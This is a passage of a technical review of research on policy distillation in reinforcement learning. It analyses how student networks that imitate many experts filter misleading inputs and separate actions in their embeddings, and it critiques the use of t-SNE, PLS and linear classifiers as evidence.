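| 27–30 | Pure noise with standard deviation 1 | Always random |

Each mixture is a weighted sum $a\cos\theta + b\sin\theta + c\,\dot\theta$, with weights drawn at random between −1 and 1. Within one level, inputs 4–13 are as informative as the true ones, since any three of them normally determine the whole state. The weights change on the next level, so a network that learned to read the velocity from input 4 will misjudge it there. Inputs 14–23 are reliable on every level but slightly noisy.

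For each level, Guillet and colleagues trained a C51 expert with two hidden layers of 32 units. The student learned from all the experts in turn, one 200-step episode at a time. The experiment did not use feature regression, so the student learned only from the experts' outputs. The main experiment used 12 levels and 150 repetitions, for a total of 1,800 experts and 150 students. The repetitions matter because training an expert sometimes failed. On the training levels, the student learned to play as well as the experts.

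With three actions, the policy fixes at most two of the embedding's 32 directions and leaves the other 30 free.

### Three criteria for a good embedding

Guillet and colleagues looked for three properties. The policy should depend strongly on the important inputs and ignore redundant or noisy ones. The embedding should group states that share a best action, which action separability measures. The policy should also keep a reasonable part of its performance on new levels.

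As in Procgen, imitating several experts at once should rule out policies that work on only one level. Guillet and colleagues expected less benefit for simpler models, such as linear ones, which have fewer ways to fit a level by accident.

On the pendulum, a policy that uses only inputs 1–3 gets the same score on every level, because the levels differ in no important way except in the other inputs. Selecting the right inputs therefore guarantees robustness, so the two results are not independent evidence.

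### Which inputs the networks use

To measure how much a network depends on input $i$, Guillet and colleagues computed how steeply its output changes with that input and added up the sizes of these gradients over a fixed grid of states $s_j$:

$$\sum_j \left| \frac{\partial\,\text{net}}{\partial x_i}(s_j) \right|$$

The experts depended on the true inputs, but also on the misleading mixtures (4–13) and quite strongly on the copies. They partly ignored the noisy mixtures and almost entirely ignored the pure noise. The 12-level student relied only on the three true inputs. When Guillet and colleagues varied the number of experts, this filtering was visible from about four experts, though a slight dependence on some misleading inputs remained.

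*Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) describes distilled students whose outputs vary more smoothly than those of their experts. A smoother network has smaller gradients for all its inputs, useful or not, so a smaller gradient on input 4 alone would be weak evidence. The relative size of the gradients within each network is more informative, and by that measure the student differs clearly from the experts because it still depends on the true inputs. In the visual games, saliency maps replace these gradients.

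### Reading the action from the embedding

To measure action separability, Guillet and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the expert's action from the embedding. They used either all 32 numbers or only the three main directions found by PLS, which picks directions that covary with the action. The table gives the mean accuracy in per cent over 20 repetitions, with the standard deviation in brackets.

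| Network | 3 directions | All 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, one level | 78.05 (4.90) | 91.29 (2.06) |
| Student of 2 experts | 75.56 (6.27) | 91.60 (2.16) |
| Student of 3 experts | 80.65 (4.87) | 93.60 (1.22) |
| Student of 4 experts | 81.33 (4.67) | 93.43 (1.87) |
| Student of 6 experts | 83.06 (5.66) | 93.68 (1.87) |
| Student of 12 experts | 88.03 (1.56) | 95.37 (0.75) |
| Student of 24 experts | 91.01 (4.60) | 95.81 (1.78) |

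With 24 experts, the classifier makes less than half as many errors on the student's embedding as on an expert's, whether it uses 3 directions or 32. Its accuracy is 13 percentage points higher on the student's embedding with 3 directions and 4.5 points higher with 32. The expert's embedding contains most of the information about the action, but spreads it over more directions than the student's, where three are nearly enough to identify the action.

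With two experts, however, the student is no better than the expert. It is 2.5 points worse with three directions and 0.3 points better with all 32, and both differences are well within the spread between repetitions. If imitation alone improved the embedding, some of the benefit should already appear with two experts.

The two-expert student also helps rule out the possibility that students' actions are easier for a linear classifier to imitate simply because of how they are computed. C51's Q-values are nonlinear functions of its embedding, whereas a student trained on action probabilities may choose its action by comparing weighted sums of its embedding's values. Any advantage from this difference would be the same for every student, regardless of its number of experts, but the two-expert student shows no sign of one.

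### Scores on new levels

Guillet and colleagues then tested experts and students on levels with freshly drawn padding. The student's scores improved with more training levels, and its average eventually matched the scores of individual experts. Matching them took more training levels than the filtering did.

The delay suggests that the slight dependence remaining at four levels still does harm. On a training level, the student can offset a small weight on input 4 with its weights on other inputs, but new mixing weights upset that balance. Testing on new levels is therefore stricter than inspecting a picture of the gradients, where a small remaining dependence is easy to miss.

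### What variety of levels could do by itself

An expert and a 12-level student differ in two ways: the student learned by imitation, and it saw 12 levels where the expert saw one. A linear policy shows how much the extra levels could explain. Let $s$ hold the three true inputs and let $M_\ell$ be the 10-by-3 matrix of mixing weights for inputs 4–13 on level $\ell$. If the network puts weights $u$ on the true inputs and $v$ on the misleading ones, its score for an action is

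$$u\cdot s + v\cdot M_\ell s = (u + M_\ell^\top v)\cdot s$$

The physics is the same on every level, so the right score for a state is the same too. For any other level $\ell$, this requires

$$(M_1 - M_\ell)^\top v = 0$$

Each level after the first adds three equations for the ten weights in $v$, so one level leaves all ten free, two leave seven, three leave four, and four leave one. With five levels, the only solution is $v = 0$, and the policy has to ignore inputs 4–13. The copies in inputs 24–26 add three more weights, which takes one more level. These counts agree well with the gradients, where the filtering appeared at about four experts with a little dependence remaining.

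The real networks are nonlinear and could in principle recognise a level from its mixtures and treat it separately, so the count is a guide rather than a proof. But it doesn't depend on an expert, so it also applies to an agent that learns from rewards on all the levels.

Song and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for a one-step control task with linear policies, where the mixtures on different levels don't overlap. Among the policies that fit $m$ levels perfectly, the one with the smallest weights takes $1/(m+1)$ of its action from the misleading inputs and the rest from the true ones. The misleading share therefore falls from a half with one level to a thirteenth with twelve. Plain gradient descent also never removes a component of the random starting weights that makes no difference on the training levels, so some of the experts' dependence on misleading inputs may be left over from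 the start of training.

The variety of levels explains much less well why the student ignored inputs 14–23. These inputs have the same mixing weights on every level, so training on more levels can't rule them out. Their noise makes the true inputs somewhat more useful to a network, but this was also the case for the experts, which still partly used the noisy ones. Imitation may have helped the student, and so may longer training. A student took about 90 minutes to train and an expert about 15. Those times would fit 300,000 steps for the student (25,000 on each of 12 levels) and 50,000 for an expert. With six times the data, even a weak penalty on noisy inputs has longer to take effect.

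### The missing controls

Separating imitation from variety takes four kinds of agent, and Guillet and colleagues report only two of them.

| | One level | All levels |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Expert | Not reported |
| Imitation | Not reported | Student |

A student of a single expert would show what imitation does when the levels stay the same. In the nearest substitute, *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022) trained PPO agents on ten levels of each Procgen game and distilled each agent into a fresh network, using only the agent's own play. Between training levels and new ones, the student's score dropped no more than the original agent's. In five games, including BigFish, the student scored clearly higher than the original agent on new levels, so imitation can help without added levels.

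Their explanation concerns how value-based agents learn. When a network learns from targets that it partly produces itself, as DQN and C51 do, some parts of the value function settle much sooner than others. In the simplest case, a table with one value per state, the error in each component shrinks in proportion to

$$e^{-t(1-\gamma\lambda)}$$

where $\lambda$ is close to 1 for a component that changes slowly from one state to the next, and −1 for one that flips sign at every step. With a discount of $\gamma = 0.99$, the flipping component settles about 200 times as fast as a constant one. Lyle and colleagues argue that fitting such jagged targets early teaches a network to treat each state separately, almost like a lookup table, and they observed this in C51 agents as well as DQN. A student sees only the finished targets and skips that phase. This could apply to the pendulum experts too,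 though the two-expert student gives little sign of it.

Other experiments kept the method fixed and changed only the variety of the training data. In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) distilled policies for a simulated robot arm that has to reach a goal from different sides. Training on two, four and eight arm positions gave returns of 0.39, 0.78 and 1.11 on new positions, while returns on the training positions stayed between 1.16 and 1.17. All these students learned by imitation, so imitation cannot account for the difference. In a harder version of the task, adding starting poses without adding training settings also raised the return on new settings, from 0.39 to 0.49.

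The other missing agent would learn by reinforcement on all 12 pendulum levels. If it also ignored inputs 4–13, distillation would not be the only way to benefit from varied levels. Song and colleagues ran a similar test, training PPO agents on ten levels of several simulated control tasks, with 100 misleading inputs each. Scores on new levels improved substantially during training for a balancing pole and a swimming robot, but not for some of the other tasks. Training on more levels evidently doesn't guarantee that reinforcement learning finds the general policy.

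Imitation might then help in a different way, by making many levels easier to learn at once. *Distillation for Efficient Multitask Manipulation Policies via Conditional Flow Matching* (2026) found that, for robots that handle objects, a single network trained directly on all the tasks did worse than the average single-task expert, even with more capacity. A student that learned from both the experts and the original data did better than that network on every set of tasks, from 2 to 16 tasks, and beat the average expert on sets of up to 8. However, these are success rates on distinct tasks, and they don't show which inputs either network used.

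On balance, the evidence suggests that variety is the main reason the pendulum student ignores inputs 4–13. The missing controls would take only 15 minutes per expert to run. If variety is the cause, a student of one expert should still depend on those inputs, because a single level would not train it to ignore them.

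## Embedding plots and linear classifiers in Breakout, Pong, CoinRun and five other games

For each of the eight visual games, Guillet and colleagues plotted each network's embedding in two dimensions, coloured every state by its best action, and measured how accurately a linear classifier could predict that action from the embedding. The classifier was more accurate for the student than for the expert in all eight games. Some of that difference may come from the way the networks compute their outputs, or from how often an agent chooses the same action.

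### One student for five games, one student for fifty levels

The experts are Rainbow agents, and the students learn by imitating them, with feature regression on the last convolutional layer. The Atari and Procgen experiments differ in scale.

| | Atari | Procgen |
|---|---|---|
| Games | Breakout, Pong, VideoPinball, Carnival, SpaceInvaders | CoinRun, BigFish, Jumper |
| Experts | One per game | One per level, 50 levels per game |
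| Students | One for all five games | One per game |
| Repetitions | 10 | 5 |
| Training of an expert | 60 iterations of 50,000 steps, about 6 hours | 30 iterations of 25,000 steps, about 80 minutes |
| Training of a student | 15 iterations of 50,000 steps, about 2 days | 8 iterations of 25,000 steps, about 12 hours |

The Procgen games alone required 750 experts. Each iteration of a student's training probably covers every level in turn. Otherwise, the CoinRun student would have trained for only 4,000 steps per level, and its 12-hour training time would be hard to explain, because an expert completes 750,000 steps in 80 minutes.

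These runs are short compared with those by the developers of Dopamine, the code library that Guillet and colleagues built on, who trained their Atari agents for about 16 times as many steps. Guillet and colleagues lacked the resources for ten repetitions at that length, and they argued that general features can form before a policy stops improving.

Most students matched their experts' scores, but those in Breakout and BigFish did not. In Breakout, the expert was still improving when its training ended, and 15 iterations were too few for the student to catch up. In BigFish, the experts averaged about 30 points on their own levels, and the student averaged about 14 over the same 50 levels. Guillet and colleagues had tried several lengths of distillation, so they doubted that more training would help. They suspected that 50 levels offer too little variety, which could explain poor play on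 new levels but is an odd explanation for poor play on the training levels. In both games, the student's embedding may differ from the expert's simply because the student plays differently.

### How t-SNE makes a map

t-SNE tries to place states close together on a page if their embeddings are close together. It first turns distances into probabilities. If $x_i$ is the embedding of state $i$, the probability that state $i$ picks state $j$ as its neighbour is

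$$p_{j\mid i} = \frac{e^{-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2}}$$

The width $\sigma_i$ sets the size of state $i$'s neighbourhood. The user chooses a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each state should have, and the algorithm adjusts each $\sigma_i$ to match it. The algorithm then averages $p_{j\mid i}$ and $p_{i\mid j}$ and rescales the result, so each pair of states has a single probability $p_{ij}$.

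The points $y_i$ on the page have probabilities of their own:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

The algorithm starts from a rough layout and moves the points to reduce the KL divergence $\sum p_{ij}\log(p_{ij}/q_{ij})$. Two points attract each other if $p_{ij}$ is larger than $q_{ij}$, and repel each other if it is smaller. Because $p_{ij}$ multiplies the logarithm, separating two true neighbours increases the divergence a lot, whereas placing two unrelated states side by side increases it only a little.

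Guillet and colleagues used the default settings of scikit-learn, a common Python library. In Space Invaders, states with the same best action form clearer groups on the student's map than on the expert's.

### What the map can hide

The size of a group in the plot means little because each $\sigma_i$ adapts to the local density, so tight and loose groups come out about equally large. The distance between two groups also means little, because pairs of states in different groups have probabilities near zero and hardly affect the layout. Researchers often interpret it as a real distance anyway, according to *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025).

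Groups can look well separated in a t-SNE map even when they are not well separated in the data, as Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) showed in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*. In the first formula, adding the same constant $C$ to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by $e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}$. The factor cancels, so the map stays the same. But a large $C$ makes all the distances nearly equal, so the clusters in the data become arbitrarily weak. Starting from a dataset of gene activity in 2,638 cells, Bergam and colleagues built a second dataset of this kind, with far weaker clusters but an almost indistinguishable map. t-SNE did preserve the order of each cell's neighbours, which was the same in both datasets.

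This matters for a policy's embedding, which can have 495 directions that don't affect the action probabilities. Suppose those directions hold random numbers that double the average squared distance between states. With so many directions, the random contributions largely average out, and the added amount varies by only about 6 per cent from pair to pair. Adding nearly the same amount to every squared distance should hardly change the map, even though half of a typical squared distance is now noise.

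Nearly identical data can also produce very different maps. When Bergam and colleagues changed the squared distances between 200 equidistant points by about 1 per cent, t-SNE produced strikingly different maps depending on the change. In another test, they added a single point at the centre of two high-dimensional clusters, and the two groups on the map disappeared.

Li and Mossel (2026), in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, proved that for a large number of random points on a high-dimensional sphere, the best possible map by t-SNE's own measure puts nearly all of them in one tiny spot. In practice the algorithm finds a worse map by that measure, which may be why its pictures are useful. When Li and Mossel tried it on a sphere with a gap through the middle, it separated the two halves, but the local arrangement within each half was unreliable.

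They also point out that rotating or flipping a finished map doesn't change its cost, so the axes have no meaning and an expert's map cannot be laid over a student's. *ENS-t-SNE* (2022) notes that maps also fail to correspond when t-SNE is fitted separately to different features of the same data. Even on identical data, *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) found that clusters and outliers can change from run to run. In other datasets the maps were very stable but showed noise, so repeating the run would not catch every problem. Repeating it would still be useful here, since a difference between expert and student means little if two maps of the same expert differ as much.

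### Earlier maps of Atari agents

Researchers had mapped Atari agents this way before, but usually to understand one agent rather than to compare two. In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) recorded the 512-number embeddings of 120,000 states per game from DQN agents playing Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman. They coloured the maps by the network's value estimates and by features extracted from the screen, such as the ball's position.

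In Breakout, the agent digs a tunnel through the left side of the wall and then keeps the ball bouncing above the bricks. States before and after the tunnel was finished lay in different clusters. Another cluster came from an emulator bug that sometimes lets the ball through an unfinished tunnel. The network gave these states the same high values as states with a finished tunnel, although the screens still showed bricks in the way. Zahavy and colleagues concluded that the embedding reflects the dynamics of the game as well as its pixels. In Seaquest, the embedding separated states mainly by oxygen level and by whether the player had picked up a diver. In Pacman, it separated them mainly by the number of bricks left to eat.

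These clusters group states by game situation, and one situation can call for several different actions. Guillet and colleagues concluded from this work that states with different best actions can lie very close together in a DQN's embedding, which they saw as a risk for generalisation. Their remedy was to make states separable by action. However, grouping states by situation may still be useful for an expert that has to predict returns.

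In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models*, Baram, Zahavy and Mannor (2016), members of the same group, called the group's earlier manual inspection of the maps tedious and said that no quantitative evidence supported its claim to have seen skills in them. They replaced manual inspection with automatic clustering into 15 to 25 groups. But the clustering used the two t-SNE coordinates and the value estimate, so any distortion in the map carried over into the clusters.

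Rusu and colleagues used t-SNE to map a student that had learned ten Atari games, with points coloured by game. The games formed separate groups in both the first convolutional layer and the last fully connected layer. The groups looked more spread out in the last layer, and the researchers thought this probably reflected the network's outputs. The separation by game is believable because the screens have so little in common, but the difference in spread is much less reliable because t-SNE evens out the sizes of groups.

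For *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018) collected agents trained with seven algorithms, including DQN and Rainbow, across 55 games. They found it unclear how a map of one agent's embedding could be used for another. Pooling two agents' embeddings in one map would not obviously help, because their features don't correspond and the map might just separate the networks.

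Such and colleagues instead built the map from the console's memory, whose 1,024 bits describe the game state in the same format for every agent. In Seaquest, the map showed that two quite different algorithms visited similar states, while a third visited different ones. This kind of map can be used to compare which states agents visit, but not how they represent those states.

### A projection fitted to the action

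t-SNE looks only at the embedding, so Guillet and colleagues added a second kind of plot that also uses the action. PLS searches for the direction $w$ along which the embedding varies most closely with the action $y$:

$$\max_{\lVert w\rVert=1}\ \mathrm{cov}\bigl(w\cdot\phi(s),\,y\bigr)^2$$

PLS then removes what that direction explains and finds the next one. The plot shows the first two directions. Unlike the axes of a t-SNE map, they are fixed weighted sums of the embedding's 512 numbers, so they can be applied to new states. In Space Invaders, the student's PLS plot does especially well at separating the states in which the best move is to go right and fire.

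The weakness of this plot is that PLS chooses its directions to separate the very colours that it then displays. Some separation will appear even if the embedding contains nothing but noise. Take 512 random numbers per state and two equally common actions, assigned at random. The first PLS direction is a sum over the states in the sample, and each state pulls that sum slightly towards its own side. If one splits the same $n$ states along this direction, the expected accuracy is about

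$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{512/n}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is 84 per cent for 512 states, 69 per cent for 2,048 and 54 per cent for 51,200. On fresh states it would be 50 per cent every time.

Guillet and colleagues do not report how many states they used, or whether they tested their classifier on states left out of the fit. Any overfitting should raise the scores of both networks, and there is no obvious reason why it would favour the student, so the absolute scores are harder to trust than the gaps between student and expert.

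### Classifier accuracy in the eight games

To quantify the impression from the plots, Guillet and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine to predict the action from the projected states. The table gives its mean accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Game | Expert | Student | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 77.00 (1.25) | 79.03 (3.50) | 2.03 |
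| Pong | 75.29 (1.90) | 80.99 (1.78) | 5.70 |
| VideoPinball | 71.23 (3.58) | 80.83 (8.43) | 9.60 |
| Carnival | 70.07 (1.13) | 72.36 (2.15) | 2.29 |
| SpaceInvaders | 76.49 (2.37) | 95.47 (1.98) | 18.98 |
| CoinRun | 92.53 (0.41) | 97.19 (0.30) | 4.66 |
| BigFish | 95.49 (2.99) | 97.96 (2.01) | 2.47 |
| Jumper | 76.10 (3.43) | 81.15 (2.71) | 5.05 |

In Pong, SpaceInvaders and CoinRun, the gap between student and expert accuracy is larger than the two standard deviations added together. SpaceInvaders stands out because the student has about a fifth as many errors as the expert. In the other five games, the ranges overlap. VideoPinball has the second-largest gap, but the student's accuracy there varied by more than eight points.

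The averages can differ even when the ranges overlap. If the deviations were calculated across the ten Atari and five Procgen repetitions, which Guillet and colleagues do not state, the gaps are about three standard errors in VideoPinball and Carnival and about two and a half in Jumper. The gaps are less than two standard errors in Breakout and BigFish, the two games in which the student failed to match its expert's score.

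The student leads in all eight games. If the results were independent and each was equally likely to favour either side, the probability of this would be 1 in 256. But the five Atari games share their students, so their results are not independent. A consistent lead is also what one would expect if some feature of the measurement favoured students in every game.

The number of PLS directions behind these scores is also unreported. On the pendulum, the student's lead was much larger when the classifier had only three directions. The student's 19-point lead in SpaceInvaders could therefore mean either that its embedding contains much more information about the action, or that both embeddings contain about the same amount and the student's concentrates it in fewer directions.

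### Guessing the most common action

An accuracy of 97 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how well a classifier could do without the embedding. If an agent picks the same action in 90 per cent of states, always guessing that action would be right 90 per cent of the time. Guillet and colleagues report no such baseline. It could be high in CoinRun, where they note that running right and jumping as soon as possible is enough to finish many levels.

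The baseline could even change the ranking if it differs between the networks. If the most common action covered 80 per cent of the expert's states and 95 per cent of the student's, the expert's classifier in CoinRun would remove 63 per cent of the errors made by always guessing that action, and the student's only 44 per cent. These shares are invented, but a student that has distilled 50 experts into one simple routine might well repeat actions more often than they do. Some Procgen actions also have the same effect as others, and a useful embedding doesn't need to capture which of two equivalent actions an expert chose.

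Whether the baselines can differ depends on whose actions the classifier predicted, and Guillet and colleagues describe this in several ways. For the PLS plots, they mention the action taken by the agent, but the colours show the optimal action. For the pendulum, they say the classifier learned to imitate the expert's policy. If it predicted the expert's action for both networks on the same states, the baselines are equal and the ranking stands. If it predicted each network's own action, a student could score higher just by choosing less varied actions.

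### What the output layer can do by itself

Part of the result may also follow from the design of the networks' output layers. In the original version of the student's method, Parisotto and colleagues applied a softmax to one weighted sum per action, so the network's top action is the one with the largest sum. The output layer is therefore already a linear classifier on the embedding, and it gives the network's own top action from all 512 numbers without error, however strange the embedding looks.

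This guarantee doesn't hold for a C51 expert. It uses a softmax to assign probabilities to each action's possible returns, then averages those returns, so the boundary between two actions can curve. For example, suppose the embedding is a single number $x$. Action A has a fixed expected return of 5, and action B leads to returns of 10, 0 and −10 with probabilities proportional to $e^3$, $e^{x-6}$ and $e^{6-x}$. B's expected return is −9.1 at $x=0$, 8.6 at $x=6$ and 0.5 at $x=12$. The agent therefore chooses A at $x=0$ and $x=12$ but B at $x=6$. A linear classifier can't reproduce these choices because it can divide the line at only one point.

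If the students had the plain output layer, they could lead in all eight games for this reason alone, without having learned a better embedding. Guillet and colleagues say they adapted the DQN architecture to the C51 output, but it is unclear whether they did this for the students too or only for the experts. Their loss for the visual games compares action probabilities, which could come directly from a plain output layer or from a softmax over C51's average returns. In the second case, both networks have the same kind of output, and the objection does not apply.

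If a student has a plain output layer, a classifier given its whole embedding should score 100 per cent when predicting the student's own top actions. The scores for the students in Breakout, Pong, VideoPinball and Carnival were between 72 and 81 per cent. So at least one of these is probably true: the students had a C51 output, the labels were not their own top actions, or the classifier received only a few PLS directions. The last seems most likely, since Guillet and colleagues describe the classifier as working on projected states. A plain output layer might still help in that case, but by an unknown amount.

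There was no sign of such an advantage in the pendulum task, but the embeddings there had only 32 numbers and the agent had only three actions. The effect could be larger with 512 numbers and up to 18 actions. Repeating the study with DQN experts would answer the question, because a DQN's top action is as easy to identify as a softmax student's.

### Separable states need not be close

Higher accuracy doesn't imply that states with the same action lie closer together, although Guillet and colleagues take it as a sign that they do. If the states of two actions formed two parallel lines, each 100 units long and one unit apart, a linear classifier would separate them perfectly. But two random states with the same action would be about 33 units apart on average, while every state would be one unit away from a state with the other action. An agent with this embedding could confuse the two actions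 after a small change to the screen, which is the failure that separability was supposed to guard against.

A more basic limit is that action separability compares the two embeddings on only one property, and does not measure whether the student represents the game as the expert does. Adding a few faint features that encode the chosen action to the expert's embedding would raise the classifier's accuracy to 100 per cent but hardly change the distances between states. Equal scores would not show similarity either, since two networks that both reach 95 per cent may agree on the action and on nothing else about the screen.

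## How the training objective shapes an agent's embedding

In the eight visual games, the experts learned to predict future rewards, while the students learned to reproduce action probabilities. That difference alone could make the best action easier to read from a student's embedding, even if the student filtered out nothing. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) compared DQN, which learns values as the experts do, with PPO, which adjusts its action probabilities directly. Both agents learned from rewards rather than by imitation, so applying the results to distillation is an inference.

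### Mirror-image states and same-action states

Take a grid of two by two squares with the goal at the top right. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, and walking into a wall leaves the agent where it is. With a discount of 0.9, the best possible play gives these Q-values:

| Square | Up | Down | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Bottom right | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
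| Bottom left | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

The top-left and bottom-right squares are mirror images across the diagonal through the goal. They have the same four Q-values in a different order, because swapping up with right and down with left turns one situation into the other. Such states are structurally equivalent. Formally, a symmetry $g$ relabels the states and actions without changing any transition probability or reward:

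$$P(s'\mid s,a) = P(g s'\mid g s, g a), \qquad r(s,a) = r(g s, g a)$$

Two states are same-action equivalent if the policy picks the same action in both. If the agent breaks the tie at the bottom-left square by going right, that square and the top-left one are equivalent in this sense, even though one is twice as far from the goal as the other. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines this grouping along with much stricter ones, such as one that merges two states only if every action has the same Q-value in both under every policy.

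A value-based network can't give mirror-image states identical embeddings, because its output layer has to assign the highest Q-value to a different action in each. But in a large maze, most of the variation in Q-values comes from the distance to the goal. A square 20 steps from the goal has a best Q-value of only 0.14, while the best and worst actions in any square differ by at most 19 per cent. A network has to represent that distance accurately if it learns values, but can ignore it if it learns only which action to take.

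### The same labyrinth, learned in two ways

Halvagal and colleagues built a grid version of a labyrinth that other researchers had used to study mice. Reaching the goal takes six two-way choices. The DQN and PPO networks both took an overhead view of the maze as input and had the same two convolutional and two fully connected layers, differing only in their output layers. Both learned to solve the maze.

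The researchers then recorded each network's activations for every position, subtracted the average, and computed the cosine similarity of every pair. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In the DQN network, structurally equivalent states had similar embeddings and same-action states had much less similar ones. The reverse was true in the PPO network. Each pattern emerged before the agent's score peaked.

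PPO also trains a value estimate, called the critic, on the same shared layers. The critic's values were less accurate than DQN's, and the shared layers were still organised by action, so the policy part of the loss evidently influenced them more than the value part did. Halvagal and colleagues note that the maze's value function groups states the same way the maze's structure does. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether DQN had learned the symmetry or simply grouped states of equal value.

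The two kinds of equivalence, structural and same-action, overlapped little enough to tell apart. Only 2.4 per cent of state pairs were structurally equivalent, while 30 per cent shared a best action. Of the structurally equivalent pairs, 62 per cent also shared a best action, so some same-action similarity in DQN was inevitable. But only 5 per cent of the same-action pairs were structurally equivalent, too few to explain PPO's pattern.

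These figures also suggest that PPO's embedding depended on more than the action. Structurally equivalent pairs were about as similar as the average pair, even though they share an action about twice as often as other pairs. If the action alone determined similarity, they should have exceeded the average by nearly half as much as same-action pairs did. This may be because many same-action pairs are neighbouring squares in a corridor, which look almost the same, while structurally equivalent squares can be far apart.

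DQN and PPO also learn from different data, since PPO uses only its current policy's play and not a memory of old steps. To separate the effect of the data from that of the objective, Halvagal and colleagues trained Deep SARSA, which learns values but uses data from its current policy. They trained it on a smaller maze with four levels of choices and retrained DQN and PPO on the same maze. SARSA grouped structurally equivalent states, as DQN did, and showed only weak grouping by action. This suggests that the objective is the main cause of the difference between DQN and PPO. However, SARSA also received extra rewards based on its distance from the goal, which may have helped it learn the structure.

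### Weaker patterns in Cartpole and Pong

Halvagal and colleagues repeated the analysis on two tasks that lack an exact list of equivalent states. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole by pushing a cart left or right, they paired 500 random states with their left-right mirror images. In Pong, they flipped the screen from top to bottom. For same-action pairs, they used the actions each trained agent chose.

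Only DQN embedded mirrored states more similarly than random pairs of states, and in Pong the difference was slight. Mirror images are only some of the symmetries in these games, and small convolutional filters may not easily detect a symmetry of the whole screen. In Cartpole, both agents had similar embeddings for states with the same action and opposed ones for states with different actions, so learning values doesn't prevent an embedding from sorting states by action. In Pong, only PPO grouped same-action states, and only in layers close to the output.

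Halvagal and colleagues also tested whether the agents could reuse what they had learned. They trained each agent on one Atari game for 10 million steps, replaced its output layer, and trained it on another game. The table compares their final scores with those of agents trained from scratch. Standard deviations are in brackets.

| First game → second game | DQN from scratch | DQN after first game | PPO from scratch | PPO after first game |
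|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong → Breakout | 4.15 (0.8) | 4.90 (1.4) | 5.13 (0.4) | 4.73 (1.0) |
| SpaceInvaders → Breakout | 4.15 (0.8) | 5.45 (0.1) | 5.13 (0.4) | 5.06 (0.2) |
| Breakout → Pong | 11.78 (1.4) | 12.69 (0.4) | 2.12 (2.9) | −1.67 (0.6) |
| SpaceInvaders → Pong | 11.78 (1.4) | 5.89 (1.9) | 2.12 (2.9) | −2.05 (3.6) |
| Breakout → SpaceInvaders | 19.27 (2.1) | 19.29 (3.0) | 15.72 (0.3) | 15.17 (4.0) |
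| Pong → SpaceInvaders | 19.27 (2.1) | 20.17 (2.3) | 15.72 (0.3) | 16.82 (1.5) |

Earlier training raised DQN's average in five of the six cases and PPO's in one. Most of the changes are small compared with the variation between runs, and each case had only three runs. Halvagal and colleagues point out that DQN gained most between SpaceInvaders and Breakout, which share a left-right symmetry, and failed to benefit when moving from SpaceInvaders to Pong, which has a top-bottom symmetry. But DQN also gained a little from Pong to SpaceInvaders, so the difference in symmetry doesn't fully explain the results.

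The researchers also trained agents on rotated screens. DQN's scores dropped less than PPO's, which is consistent with DQN's embedding reflecting the game's structure. The researchers describe the link between structural grouping and transfer as a correlation. They suggest training PPO with an added loss that rewards structural grouping to test whether its transfer improves.

### What a policy needs and what a value needs

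Procgen is a closer parallel to the 50-level students, because an agent there can learn to recognise individual levels. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) compared PPO agents that had separate policy and value networks with the usual agents that share one. The separate policy network's embedding contained 20 per cent less information than the shared network's about which training level the agent was in, and the separate value network's contained 35 per cent more.

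They explain this with an imaginary assembly-line inspector who accepts or rejects one part at a time. The smallest embedding that supports the best policy has two points, one for "accept" and one for "reject". An embedding that predicts the inspector's future reward needs a point for each possible total, which depends on how many parts are left and therefore on the level. That embedding is useless for choosing an action, because a good part and a defective one can have the same value.

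A student that learns only actions has less need than its expert to track the level. So changing the objective might remove some misleading cues even if the student didn't have to reconcile 50 experts.

### Why copying actions would pull states together

Researchers who study image classifiers call the extreme form of this grouping neural collapse. In neural collapse, which occurs late in training, the embeddings of all images in a class converge on a single point, and the points for different classes spread out evenly around their common centre. With $K$ classes, the cosine of the angle between the directions from the centre to any two of these points is $-1/(K-1)$. The angle is 120 degrees for three classes and about 93 degrees for 18.

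The gradient of the distillation loss shows why something similar could happen in a student. For a softmax student with output vectors $w_a$, gradient descent on the KL loss pushes the embedding of state $s$ in the direction

$$\sum_a \bigl(\pi_E(a\mid s) - \pi_S(a\mid s)\bigr)\,w_a$$

Training pushes the student's embedding towards the output vectors of actions that the student rates too low and away from those of actions it rates too high. The screen affects this push only through the student's and the target's action probabilities, so training pushes the embeddings of two different-looking screens with the same target towards the same action probabilities. When the target puts almost all its probability on one action, this groups screens by their best action. When two actions are nearly tied in the target, the embedding should lie between the groups for those actions.

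The bracketed differences sum to zero, so with 18 actions every push lies within the 17 directions that affect the policy. Tight grouping in the other 495 directions must have another cause, such as a penalty on large weights. If the student instead minimised squared error on the Q-values, the bracketed terms would be differences in Q-values, and states with the same best action but different values would stay apart.

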